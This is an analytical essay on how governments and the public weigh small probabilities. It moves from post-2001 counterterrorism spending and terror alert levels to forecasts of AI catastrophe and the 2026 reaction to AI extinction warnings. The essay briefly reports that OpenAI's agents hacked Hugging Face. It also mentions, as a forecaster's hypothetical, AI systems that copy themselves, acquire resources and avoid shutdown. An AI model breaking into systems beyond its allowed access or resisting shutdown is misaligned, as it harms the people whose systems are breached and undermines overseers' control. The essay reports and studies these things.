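US pandemic funding faded after each outbreak, but counterterrorism funding rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and stayed high. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, estimate that domestic counterterrorism spending rose from about $25 billion a year before the attacks to about $100 billion a year a decade later.

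In the first months after the September 11 attacks, a large increase in security spending was easy to defend. Intelligence officials estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the United States, and New York's mayor, Rudy Giuliani, later recalled that security experts had expected dozens of similar attacks. By 2005, though, the FBI and other agencies had not found a single true al-Qaeda cell in the country, according to *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011). Spending did not fall when the estimate of the threat did.

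### Treating 1% as certain

*The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), by the journalist Ron Suskind, attributes to Vice President Dick Cheney a rule that would explain this. According to Suskind, when officials were discussing in November 2001 whether Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, Cheney said the government had to treat even a 1% chance as a certainty when deciding how to respond.

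Suppose a government faces two threats and can afford a programme against only one. Either programme would halve the probability of the threat it targets.

| | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 1% | 5% |
| Loss if it happens | $1.2 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Value of halving it under the cost rule | $6 billion a year | $25 billion a year |
| Value of halving it if both count as certain | $600 billion a year | $500 billion a year |

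The cost rule favours the programme against B by about four to one. The doctrine favours the programme against A, because it treats both threats as certain, so only the losses differ. It would also justify a programme costing $100 billion a year against either threat, at least four times what the programme is worth.

If threat A rose from 1% to 5%, the value of halving it would rise from $6 billion to $30 billion under the cost rule but stay at $600 billion under the doctrine. An official who follows the doctrine therefore has no reason to find out whether a risk above 1% is rising. That official would also see no gain in cutting a risk from 5% to 2%, since the doctrine would still treat it as certain. The doctrine does not cover risks below 1%. If officials treat those as zero, a rise from 0.9% to 1.1% would take them from ignoring a risk to responding as if it were certain.

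The doctrine can also contradict itself. Officials would have to treat a 1% chance that invading a country would start a wider war as a certainty too, so they would have to both invade and stay out. The security analyst Bruce Schneier, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, complains that worst-case thinking in general can support any position or its opposite.

Cheney's rule is better advice when the response is cheap and urgent than when it is a war. A nuclear bomb at New York's Grand Central Station might do $5 trillion of damage, so a 1% chance of one each year means an expected loss of $50 billion a year. Spending a few million dollars to investigate the scientists would be worthwhile even if the chance were far lower. Suskind was reporting a remark from a private meeting, and it may not describe how the administration set its budgets.

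### Fear in the market and in the budget

Probability neglect, which the electric-shock experiments suggested, is more likely to influence budgets than any formal doctrine is. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2003) argued that terrorists exploit it, because an attack can cause far more fear than its probability and harm would justify, and the fear then shapes the law. He also argued that fear is itself a harm, so a government may be right to reduce even unjustified fear if doing so is worth the money. An airport guard who never stops an attack could therefore pass the cost rule if passengers relax and fly, though more guards might also make them more nervous.

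Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) found in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* that people offered more for flight insurance covering only terrorism than for flight insurance covering death from any cause. The any-cause policy cannot be worth less, because it covers terrorism as well as other causes such as engine failure. People probably offered more for the terrorism policy because terrorism is easier to picture than "any cause". The purchases were hypothetical, but Johnson and colleagues thought real insurance markets showed similar distortions.

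The Department of Homeland Security, created after the 2001 attacks, made a comparable mistake when it decided which sites to protect. It often gave each site up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one, then added the two numbers. A site with 80 points for vulnerability and consequences that nobody would ever attack would therefore outrank a site with 50 that terrorists were certain to attack, by 80 to 70. Multiplying the two numbers, as the cost rule requires, would give the first site a score of zero.

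A National Research Council committee concluded in 2010 that most of the Department of Homeland Security's risk analyses deserved little confidence, except those for natural disasters, which it called near the state of the art. The department therefore had people who could analyze risk well, but its terrorism analyses did not meet the same standard. Excessive preventive action against terrorism is an example of what Zeckhauser and Sunstein call "action bias," which they think is especially likely when officials can claim credit for responding.

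### How many attacks would the money have to stop?

Nobody knows how many attacks the extra $75 billion a year prevented, so Mueller and Stewart calculated how many it would have to prevent to pay for itself. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had already cut the risk by 45%, and that the new spending cut it by another 50 percentage points. They deliberately chose both figures to favor the new spending.

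| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks that terrorists would have to attempt, with no security at all | Attacks the new money would have to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year | 750 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 150 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 15 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 in 4 years | 3 in 8 years |
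| Nuclear bomb in a port | $1 trillion | 3 in 20 years | 3 in 40 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 3 in 100 years | 3 in 200 years |

Their 2011 article gives a more striking figure of 1,667 attacks a year at $100 million each, or more than four a day. That version assumed that the new spending cut the risk by 45 percentage points, so it would have to stop 750 of those attacks, about two a day, although the abstract reads as if it had to stop them all. In the twelve years after September 2001, 54 cases of Islamist terrorism or planned terrorism came to light in the United States, and the attackers killed 19 people.

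The Cato Institute (2022) calculated that domestic counterterrorism spending would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to justify its cost, valuing each life at $15 million. Terrorists had killed about a dozen people a year since 2001. Mueller is a fellow at Cato, a libertarian think tank, so this is not independent confirmation of his work.

Some counterterrorism spending easily passes a cost-benefit test. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If that cut the risk by 90%, it would be justified as long as an attack on the scale of September 2001 would otherwise happen at least once every 60 years. Mueller and Stewart also think hardened cockpit doors are cost-effective. But they think air marshals and full-body scanners, which together cost nearly as much as the FBI's programme, reduce the risk by a negligible amount.

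### What the tally could be missing

The 19 deaths occurred with security in place, but the cost rule should use the number that would have occurred without it, which would be higher if security deterred attacks. Even a large allowance for deterrence leaves the benefit far below the spending. Nineteen deaths in twelve years is about 1.6 a year. If security had prevented 95% of the harm, there would have been about 32 deaths a year without it, and preventing all of them would be worth $320 million at $10 million a death. To be worth $75 billion, the new spending would have to prevent 7,500 deaths a year, more than 4,000 times the observed number.

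Mueller and Stewart also note that terrorists hatched few plots in the months just after September 2001, although most of the new measures were not yet working. They add that the authorities convicted some suspected terrorists of minor offences and released them after short sentences, and that none of these people turned up in a later plot.

Another objection is that terrorists who find one target guarded can choose another. Those who wanted to attack the American military at home, for instance, typically chose recruiting offices in cities over well-guarded bases. This adaptation makes past attack rates a poor guide to what would happen if security were relaxed, which favours caution about cuts. But it also lowers the value of guarding any single kind of target. If a measure stops 80% of attacks on airliners and three quarters of the attackers go elsewhere, the total falls by only 20%, and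 the measure needs four times as many attempted attacks to pay for itself. Adaptation is therefore a better argument for the FBI, which pursues attackers wherever they intend to strike, than for body scanners.

The nuclear case is the hardest to dismiss because a single bomb could outweigh every other attack in the table. The absence of a nuclear attack since 2001 is weak evidence against it. Even at the break-even rate of 3% a year, there would be a 69% chance of twelve years without a bomb.

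But the money would also have to be spent on stopping nuclear bombs, and Mueller and Stewart write that the vast majority of it went toward stopping much smaller attacks. If the yearly chance of a $5 trillion bomb were 1%, and the whole $75 billion halved that chance, it would prevent only $25 billion in expected losses a year. A programme to secure nuclear material that cut the chance by a tenth would be worth $5 billion a year. Someone who accepts Cheney's 1% and multiplies it by the damage could therefore justify a large nuclear programme and much less spending on everything else.

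### The roads after September 2001

After the September 11 attacks, many Americans avoided flying, and some of them drove instead, which is far more dangerous per mile. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (Gigerenzer, 2004) estimated that 353 more people than usual died on the roads in the last three months of 2001, more than the 256 people killed on the four hijacked planes.

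*Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) extended the count to a year and estimated 1,595 extra deaths. Gigerenzer compared each month's fatal crashes with the 1996–2000 average, which he raised by nine crashes a month because 2001 had been slightly above it before the attacks. Traffic had been growing by about 1% a year. It grew by about 3% for the twelve months after the attacks and then by 0.5%, and fatal crashes returned to normal when growth slowed. The growth was strongest on rural interstate highways, where people make the long trips that could replace a flight.

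Other researchers reached different totals. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, controlled for weather, road conditions and time trends, and estimated 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 overall. An earlier version had put the toll at 1,200, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths* (2005). Su, Tran and colleagues doubted in 2009 that Americans had driven more. They argued that deaths had risen only in the Northeast, near New York, and that stress had made people drive worse.

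Driving probably did increase, since monthly miles per person were about 27 higher in late 2001 than a year earlier, and the usual yearly rise was about 10. But the extra miles are unlikely to explain the larger estimates of the death toll. Americans flew roughly 500 billion domestic miles a year before the attacks, and air travel fell by about 16%, or 20 billion miles, in the last quarter of 2001. If people had driven all those miles, one person to a car, at the usual 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about 300 more would have died. That is close to Gigerenzer's figure for the quarter and less than a third of Blalock's. Deaths per mile also rose, by about 4% in the average state and 11% in the Northeast, so worse driving seems to account for some of the toll.

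Fear may not explain all of the switch to driving either. Blalock told the Cornell paper that "security hassles" had also discouraged people from flying. If so, the government's own response caused some of the road deaths. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that airport delays were still causing 500 or more road deaths a year, nearly twice the number of people on the four planes. By that estimate, screening would have to prevent more than 500 deaths a year to save lives overall.

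Spaniards behaved differently after bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed about 200 people in March 2004. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) found that they took fewer trains but did not drive more, and road deaths did not rise. Gigerenzer suggests this is because Spaniards rely less on cars, have better public transport and had lived with terrorism for decades. Avoiding a feared risk can therefore lead to many deaths or almost none, depending on what people do instead.

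### Alert levels that seldom came down

Governments also warned the public directly. In March 2002 the United States introduced a five-colour threat scale, rising from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). Over eight years the level changed 17 times but was always yellow or orange, except in August 2006, when it reached red, according to the Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level*. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) shows that in December 2010 the level was yellow for the country and orange for all flights.

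A government task force reviewed the colour-coded alert scale in 2009 and found that the public was at best indifferent to it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe* reports that the group wanted blue to become the normal level, and wanted officials to lower a raised alert within 15 days unless they had a reason to keep it. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, Schneier criticised the scale because the colours required no particular action from anyone, though officials at one point advised people to buy plastic sheeting and duct tape. The military's similar scale, DEFCON, has specific procedures for each level.

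In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its color-coded threat levels with alerts about specific threats, each with an end date. The old level stayed in place until officials changed it, but an alert lapses unless they renew it. The department issued nothing under the new system until December 2015, when it added a milder category called a bulletin. It has often replaced an expiring bulletin with another.

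Britain has published a terrorism threat level since August 2006. According to Sky News' *How the UK's terror threat levels work* (2026), it has never been below "substantial", the third of five levels, and has most often been at "severe", the fourth. Officials have raised it to "critical", the top level, four times. After the 2017 Parsons Green attack, they lowered it from critical within days but then kept it at severe for more than two years. The next spell at severe that Sky describes lasted only from November 2021 to February 2022. The level does fall, though usually more slowly than it rises. Its never having dropped below substantial may be accurate for a country with frequent attacks.

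The latest rise, from substantial to severe, came on 30 April 2026 after a stabbing in Golders Green, north London. The government's notice, *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026), says that the stabbing was not the only reason and that the threat had been growing for some time. If so, the level had lagged behind the estimated threat until an attack drew attention to it. The level was still severe on 22 September, according to the banner above Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026).

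The British threat levels don't give numerical probabilities. ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026) defines substantial as "an attack is likely" and severe as "an attack is highly likely", and mentions timing only for critical, when an attack is highly likely "in the near future". If the chance of an attack is 90% over a year, it is about 17% over a month and 4% over a week, so the same danger could be highly likely or highly unlikely depending on the period. The levels also cover every kind of attack, from a stabbing to a nuclear bomb, so a fivefold rise in the chance of the worst kind could leave the level unchanged.

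There is little direct evidence on whether people act on the threat levels, and the British government asks little of them. The April notice advised the public to be "alert but not alarmed" and to report anything that didn't feel right. That is about as much as most people need to do, because even if an attack that killed ten people were certain within the year, the average resident's chance of dying in it would be about 1 in 7 million. Organisations have more to decide, and ProtectUK (2026) advised them to review their security plans. But when the level changes from "likely" to "highly likely", a stadium manager deciding whether to hire more guards cannot tell how much more likely an attack has become, which they need to know to decide.

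## How have estimates of AI catastrophe moved, and what do the movements mean?

Unlike Britain's threat levels, forecasts of AI catastrophe nearly always include a number. But they cover such different outcomes and time windows that comparing a 2022 figure with a 2026 one can easily suggest a rise that no forecaster reported.

### The main estimates

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, explained them and argued in teams. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Participants could win prizes for persuasive arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion barely changed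 either group's forecasts.

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. About 20,000 people were invited to the survey, and 2,778 took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined because many of the questions seemed to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If sceptics were more likely to decline, the 5% is too high.

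Prominent individuals tend to give higher figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, at 20% and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10–25%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several figures from the warnings of September 2026, each with its own conditions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives the full range as effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy).

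The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later expert panel that assumed AI would advance rapidly by 2030. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause.

| Who and when | Estimate | Outcome | Time window or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 |
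| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None |
| Dario Amodei, by 2025 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | None |
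| Later expert panel | 10% | AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100, if AI advances rapidly by 2030 |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 12.3% | AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | By 2100 |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | More than 10% | Human extinction | Within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2026 | About 50% | Human extinction | None |
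| Marcus Williams of OpenAI, September 2026 | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

### Is 0.38% small?

Few people would call 70% in three years or 10% in ten years a small probability. The tournament's figures are harder to classify. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year. Hubinger's 10% in ten years is more than 200 times as high on the same yearly basis.

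Even 1 in 20,000 a year is about five times the usual limit that American nuclear regulators set for a reactor's total risk of a large radiation release. A 0.38% risk is also large under the cost rule. With eight billion lives at stake, it is an expected loss of about 30 million lives, or 390,000 a year. At $2.2 million for each death prevented, a measure that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth about $8.6 billion a year.

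People who work with these numbers also disagree about whether they are small. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, called even the superforecasters' 1% for extinction from any cause a large probability. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reply that 15% is about a thousand times too high for that label.

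*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports that 61% of the national security practitioners it surveyed thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Because respondents judged the risk against their own limits, two of them could give the same answer with one thinking of 0.1% and the other of 20%.

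### 2% or 1 in 30 million

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, when they were asked for a percentage, was 2%, close to the AI experts' figure.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median for AI extinction was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than before. Taken literally, the earlier median implies 160 million expected deaths and the later one about 270.

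Two things changed between the surveys, so nobody can tell which one caused the drop. The answer format may have caused it. A percent sign after the blank encourages whole numbers, so someone who thinks extinction almost impossible may still write 1 or 2. With "1 in X", the same person can go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 by adding three zeros. The reaction of the homeowners who found "1 in 100" more worrying than "1%" slightly supports this explanation, since someone who feels that way would need a larger X to express the same low level of worry.

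But the examples, rather than the format, may have lowered the answers. Someone who has just read about the chances of being killed by lightning or of a newborn becoming president can compare extinction with those very unlikely events, and if it seems less likely than being killed by lightning, the answer has to be below 1 in 300,000. The same people had also answered once before, so some may have thought harder the second time. Separating these explanations would take at least four randomly chosen groups, covering each format with and without examples. The group given percentages and examples would read that the lifetime risk of being killed by lightning is about 0.0003%. A further group could see examples of more common events, such as rolling a five with one die.

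Claims that the public now thinks AI catastrophe more likely depend heavily on survey method. If a later poll found a median of 5%, the public's estimate would appear to have risen either 2.5-fold or 1.5 million-fold since 2022, depending on which of the two surveys is the baseline. Repeating the same question with the same kind of sample would show whether concern had grown, but not by how much in absolute terms, because nobody knows which baseline is closer to what people believe.

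The wording probably affects experts less than it affected the graduates, because experts have usually thought about the subject before anyone asks. Nobody knows how much less, and the effect on the graduates was so large that even a much weaker one would matter. If experts' answers fell by a factor of 600 instead of 600,000, their 3% would become 1 in 20,000. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

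### Rises that come from the question or the sample

Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a version of the question researchers had answered in 2023. Their mean was 50.5%, and their median fell between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap largely to who chose to attend. It also cites changes in the wording, the use of ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and two years of progress in AI. Of these, only the progress in AI could be a reason for other people to worry more.

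*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models from 33 developers answered the same question with about 10%. That is twice the researchers' median, but it doesn't show that the risk doubled, because models learn from text in which people argue about these percentages and their answers partly repeat it.

A misremembered figure can also look like a rise. In the interview, Karger at one point recalled the tournament's AI extinction estimates as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, but those were the estimates for extinction from any cause. A listener who knew that the published expert estimate for AI was 3% could have concluded that it had doubled.

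The superforecasters in 2022 and the four AI models in 2026 estimated the probability of nearly the same outcome, a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. The superforecasters gave 2.13% and the models gave 12.3%. Both the type of forecaster and the forecasting method changed between the two estimates, so four years of AI progress may explain much of the sixfold difference or little of it. Asking the 2022 participants the same question again would help to settle this.

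### What the first results showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, four of them about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
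| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk depended partly on their expectation of slow progress. When the organisers asked them to suppose that advanced AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate more than quadrupled, to 1%. Faster progress should therefore have raised their estimates. But 1% is still below the experts' 3%, so disagreement about the speed of progress explains only part of the gap.

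A reader who trusted both groups equally in 2022 would have put the risk at about 1.7%, the average of 0.38% and 3%. If the four results count as a single piece of evidence, they favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1, and the weighted average rises to 2.3%. If they count as four independent pieces, the odds are about 65 to 1 and the average rises to 3%. The right weighting lies between the two, because the same advances drove all four scores.

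This calculation assumes that a group that was right about the speed of AI progress is more likely to be right about extinction, and the tournament gives little reason to think so. Across all participants, accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. The two groups were also about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in green technology too, and were closer to the truth there. Clean hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Expecting slow change is a good habit in most fields, but it failed for AI. The results are therefore a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' dates for AI and a weaker reason to distrust their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk.

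Evidence might eventually bring the two sides together, but probably not soon. In a follow-up project, the Institute asked 22 people, about half of them worried experts and half sceptics, to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group initially put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Learning whether the most informative event they found had happened would narrow this gap of about 25 points by only about one point on average.

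The sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They thought there was about a 1% chance of this happening by 2030. Their answers are consistent, because a 1% chance of a 1% risk is 0.01%, only a tenth of their current estimate.

The two groups disagreed most about timing. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

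### When the date of advanced AI moves

A forecaster who comes to expect advanced AI sooner will raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by any near date, even if their view of how dangerous the AI is stays the same. The AI Futures Project, a small research group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, has changed its dates several times in the past year.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before then. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The dates hardly changed in August, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*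 (2026).

Then on 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Until then Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given even odds of its arriving before 2029. The main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large from AI by November.

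This was real evidence against the reason for the December delay, but it is a single estimate with a wide margin of error. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at 1.3 the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.2 times. Under Augenblick and Rabin's test, four revisions in a year, first later and then earlier, could be a sign of overreaction or of evidence that shifted back and forth, but four are too few to tell which.

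Suppose someone thinks superhuman AI has a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe whenever it arrives, and news raises their estimate of the chance that it arrives before 2029 from 50% to 90%. Their estimate of the risk from AI built before 2029 then rises from 5% to 9%. If the same news raises their estimate of the chance that it arrives this century from 95% to 98%, the risk for the century rises only from 9.5% to 9.8%. A headline could report that the risk had nearly doubled, even though the risk for the century had barely changed.

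For a government, this kind of change is mostly a reason to act earlier. If the dangerous system arrives in one year, a safety programme that needs four years to produce results becomes less useful, and a rule that can take effect within months becomes more useful. A larger budget is justified only if the earlier date also makes the technology more dangerous, which it might by leaving less time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. If the 10% in the example became 15%, the risk for the century would rise to 14.7%, and nearly all of that rise would come from the higher estimate of the danger.

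People quoting these forecasts can also change the time window by accident. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, correctly quotes Hubinger's "more than 10% within the next decade" but a few lines later calls it a chance of extinction by 2030. A 10% risk over about four years instead of ten means a yearly risk about 2.5 times as high.

### Can policy rest on these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments owe people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that nobody can justify a number for AI extinction. There are no similar past events to count, as insurers count car accidents, and no theory of technology and politics comparable to the one astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. That leaves trusting people with a good record at other forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to probabilities in general, or to forecasting as a private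 exercise.

A forecaster's track record can't reveal whether they exaggerate the probability of rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and by less than one percentage point. Telling them apart with confidence would take roughly 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Yet the second forecaster would report a one-in-a-million extinction risk as 1%.

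They also expect the errors to tend to be overestimates, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Shendruk adds that combining many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number.

Combining forecasts did help on the questions that have answers, though. The tournament's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts. That is a good reply to the general claim, but it can't rule out a bias that most participants share.

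The stronger reply is that policymakers cannot avoid forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. That is also a judgement of probability about an unprecedented event, with no better track record, and leaving out the number makes it harder to see what would prove it wrong. Crowds of forecasters have also done well on some events that looked unusual. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. Invasions have far more precedents than extinction does, so this example supports the method more than any particular estimate for AI.

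The tournament results also weaken the 2024 essay's advice that anyone who does rely on these estimates should prefer the forecasting specialists to the AI experts. The experts did better on the AI questions that have since resolved.

The two sides are closer on policy than their argument suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want measures that help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. The cost rule can test whether a measure meets that standard. With eight billion lives at stake and $2.2 million a death, a programme costing $10 billion a year is worth the money if it removes about 1.2% of the superforecasters' risk. At the graduates' 1 in 30 million, it could never be worth the money, because removing the whole risk would be worth only about $7.5 million a year. For this programme, whether the risk is 0.38% or 3% therefore matters much less than whether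 0.38% is thousands of times too high. A critic can fairly say that the 1.2% is as much a guess as the risk.

A reader of their essay raised a further problem with the baseline. Astronomers can state an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth if nobody tries to deflect it, but AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Some members of the later expert panel expected early disasters to lead to protective laws before a tenth of humanity had died, so their estimates already assumed a response. A minister who decided from a low estimate that no law was needed would remove one of the reasons the estimate was low.

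A biased forecaster can still be informative about change. If someone always exaggerates tenfold and their estimate rises from 1% to 5%, the true risk has risen from 0.1% to 0.5%. The estimates correctly show a fivefold increase, but the risk has risen by 0.4 percentage points instead of four. Asking the same people the same question every year could therefore show that the danger was growing, but not how much to spend on reducing it. This works only while the exaggeration stays constant, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that giving a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment to a cause. If more people start doing this, the estimates will rise even if the danger does not.

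## How did lawmakers and the public react to AI extinction odds in 2026?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward AI that can improve itself, and wrote that the people building it believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

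Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by 11 September dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action.

### A number that was already public

Hubinger's figure was not high by the standards of the field. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, at 10–20%, and Elon Musk at up to 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Hubinger's company, told Axios in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". People who already knew these figures learned from Hubinger mainly that researchers below the chief executive shared the worry.

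Most people did not know the odds of extinction from AI. For someone who had never thought about the risk, an estimate of 10% was a rise from roughly zero, much like the jump Sunstein describes when an "off-screen" risk comes into view.

Hubinger's estimate of 10% over ten years works out to about 1% a year. Amodei gave no time period for his 25%. If he meant the next 75 years, the yearly risk would be about 0.4%, and Hubinger's would be nearly three times as high. But Amodei may have had a shorter period in mind, and "really, really badly" covers more than extinction, so the two figures can't be ranked with any confidence.

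Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models is low. American health officials made the same distinction in February 2020, between a small danger now and a large one later. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted the remark, but both Axios articles left it out, so their readers could not tell that Hubinger thought nearly all of the 10% came from systems that don't exist yet.

### Why was the reaction stronger this time?

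The money Coxon gave up to speak out may have mattered more than his being an insider who used his own name. Amodei had already done that as a chief executive, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Solender reports that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and Axios reports that the company was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Giving up that money suggests Coxon was probably sincere, though not necessarily right, and he had spent only four months at Anthropic.

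The share sale also gave people a reason for suspicion. Some treated Hubinger's post as marketing, since warning that a product might kill everyone implies that it is powerful, and others as a communications blunder. The marketing theory fits badly with his statement that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which is an odd thing to tell investors. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults on 13–15 September, in which about half thought that AI leaders who give such warnings believe them and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

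In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) cites such incidents as background to the warnings. The bushfire and luggage experiments suggest that people take a stated probability more seriously when they can recall something similar. The summer's break-ins gave people such an example, but they can't have caused the rush in Congress by themselves, because it began weeks later, with Coxon's post.

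Politics helped too. The midterm elections were eight weeks away, and voters were already angry about data centres, power bills and jobs.

All of this happened at once, so the episode can't show which cause mattered most. It is also weak evidence about the effect of the extinction odds, because the lines the press quoted from Coxon's post contain a deadline but no probability.

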